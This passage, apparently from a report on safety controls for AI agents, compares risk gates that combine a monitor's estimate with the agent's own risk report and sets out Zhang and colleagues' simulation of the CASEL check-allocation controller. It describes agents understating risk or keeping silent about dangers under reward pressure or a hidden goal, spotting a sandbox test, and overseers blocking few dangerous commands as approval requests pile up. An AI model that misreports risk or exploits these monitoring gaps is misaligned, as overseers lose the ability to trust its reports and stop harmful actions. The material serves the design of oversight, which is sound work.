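Suppose the threshold is 0.001, the outside estimate is 0.0015 and the agent reports 0.0001. A gate that averaged the two estimates would get 0.0008 and allow the action. Under the raise-only rule, the risk stays at 0.0015 and the gate blocks the action.

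A low report now has the same effect as no report. The agent can't get an action through the gate by reporting a low risk, whether the low number comes from leniency toward its own work, reward pressure or a hidden goal. How much this protects depends on how much damage an understated risk does. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, halving every estimated probability raised the share of runs with a seriously harmful error from 7.0% in the main test to 16.6%.

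Under the raise-only rule, a harmful action still runs if the outside estimator misses the danger and the agent doesn't report it. In the table above, honest reports stop 20 additional harmful actions, and all 20 would run if the agent kept quiet. Training that rewards finished tasks may encourage agents to keep quiet, because a warning can lose them an approval but can never gain them one.

A developer can check whether an agent has learned to stay silent about dangers by running it in a sandbox with known dangers and counting how many it reports. If the count falls during training while the number of harmful actions doesn't, the agent probably has. The test fails if the agent can tell the sandbox from real work.

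Blocking an action whenever either the monitor or the agent flags it increases false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and the agent independently flags 5%, the gate will stop about 6%. An agent that flags every action would make the system unusable, so the operator has to calibrate the agent's warnings before letting them block anything.

A low outside estimate can also do harm by reassuring the agent. In one of Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead with a publication. The operator should record the agent's own estimate before showing the agent the outside one, so that the outside estimate doesn't suppress the agent's doubts.

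### Matching the check to the consequence

All of these arrangements still leave open how thorough each check should be. The controller that Zhang and colleagues call CASEL chooses the option with the lowest total of remaining expected harm and cost:

γ × p × H + cost of the check

γ is the share of failures that remains after the check. Zhang and colleagues assume that γ is 0.42 for automatic verification, 0.15 for a sandbox trial and 0.04 for human approval. Ignoring the cost of interrupting people, a check is better than direct execution if (1 − γ) × p × H exceeds the cost of the check. This is the earlier rule without false alarms.

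CASEL's estimate of H starts from fixed facts about the tool, such as whether it can change data or move money, and then scales with the number of records or the amount involved. An agent would find it harder to understate these than to understate a probability. The type of action also limits how it can be tested beforehand. A sandbox is useful for an edit that can be undone, but a trial run of a bank transfer may be impossible.

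Zhang and colleagues compared ways of allocating checks in simulated runs of 20 actions, all with the same computing budget:

| Checks go first to actions with the highest | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| (CASEL: lowest total of harm and cost) | 7.0% | 8.7% |

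Ranking by consequence alone prevented the most serious errors, and it needs no risk estimate. It let through more smaller errors, so average harm was slightly higher than with CASEL or the product. CASEL's advantage over the product is that it asks people less often. When CASEL could use only automatic verification, serious errors rose to 15.5%, so most of its benefit came from access to stronger checks for the actions that needed them.

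In another test, giving each run a fixed risk budget raised serious errors to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once a run had used up its budget, the controller applied its strongest checks to harmless actions late in the run.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed values of γ. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of failures, but the testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, serious errors rose to 21.0%. The number of requests also matters. CASEL makes about 1.7 approval requests per run, so a person supervising 30 runs in one sitting would get about 52. By that point in a session, Anthropic's testers were blocking only about 5% of the dangerous commands.
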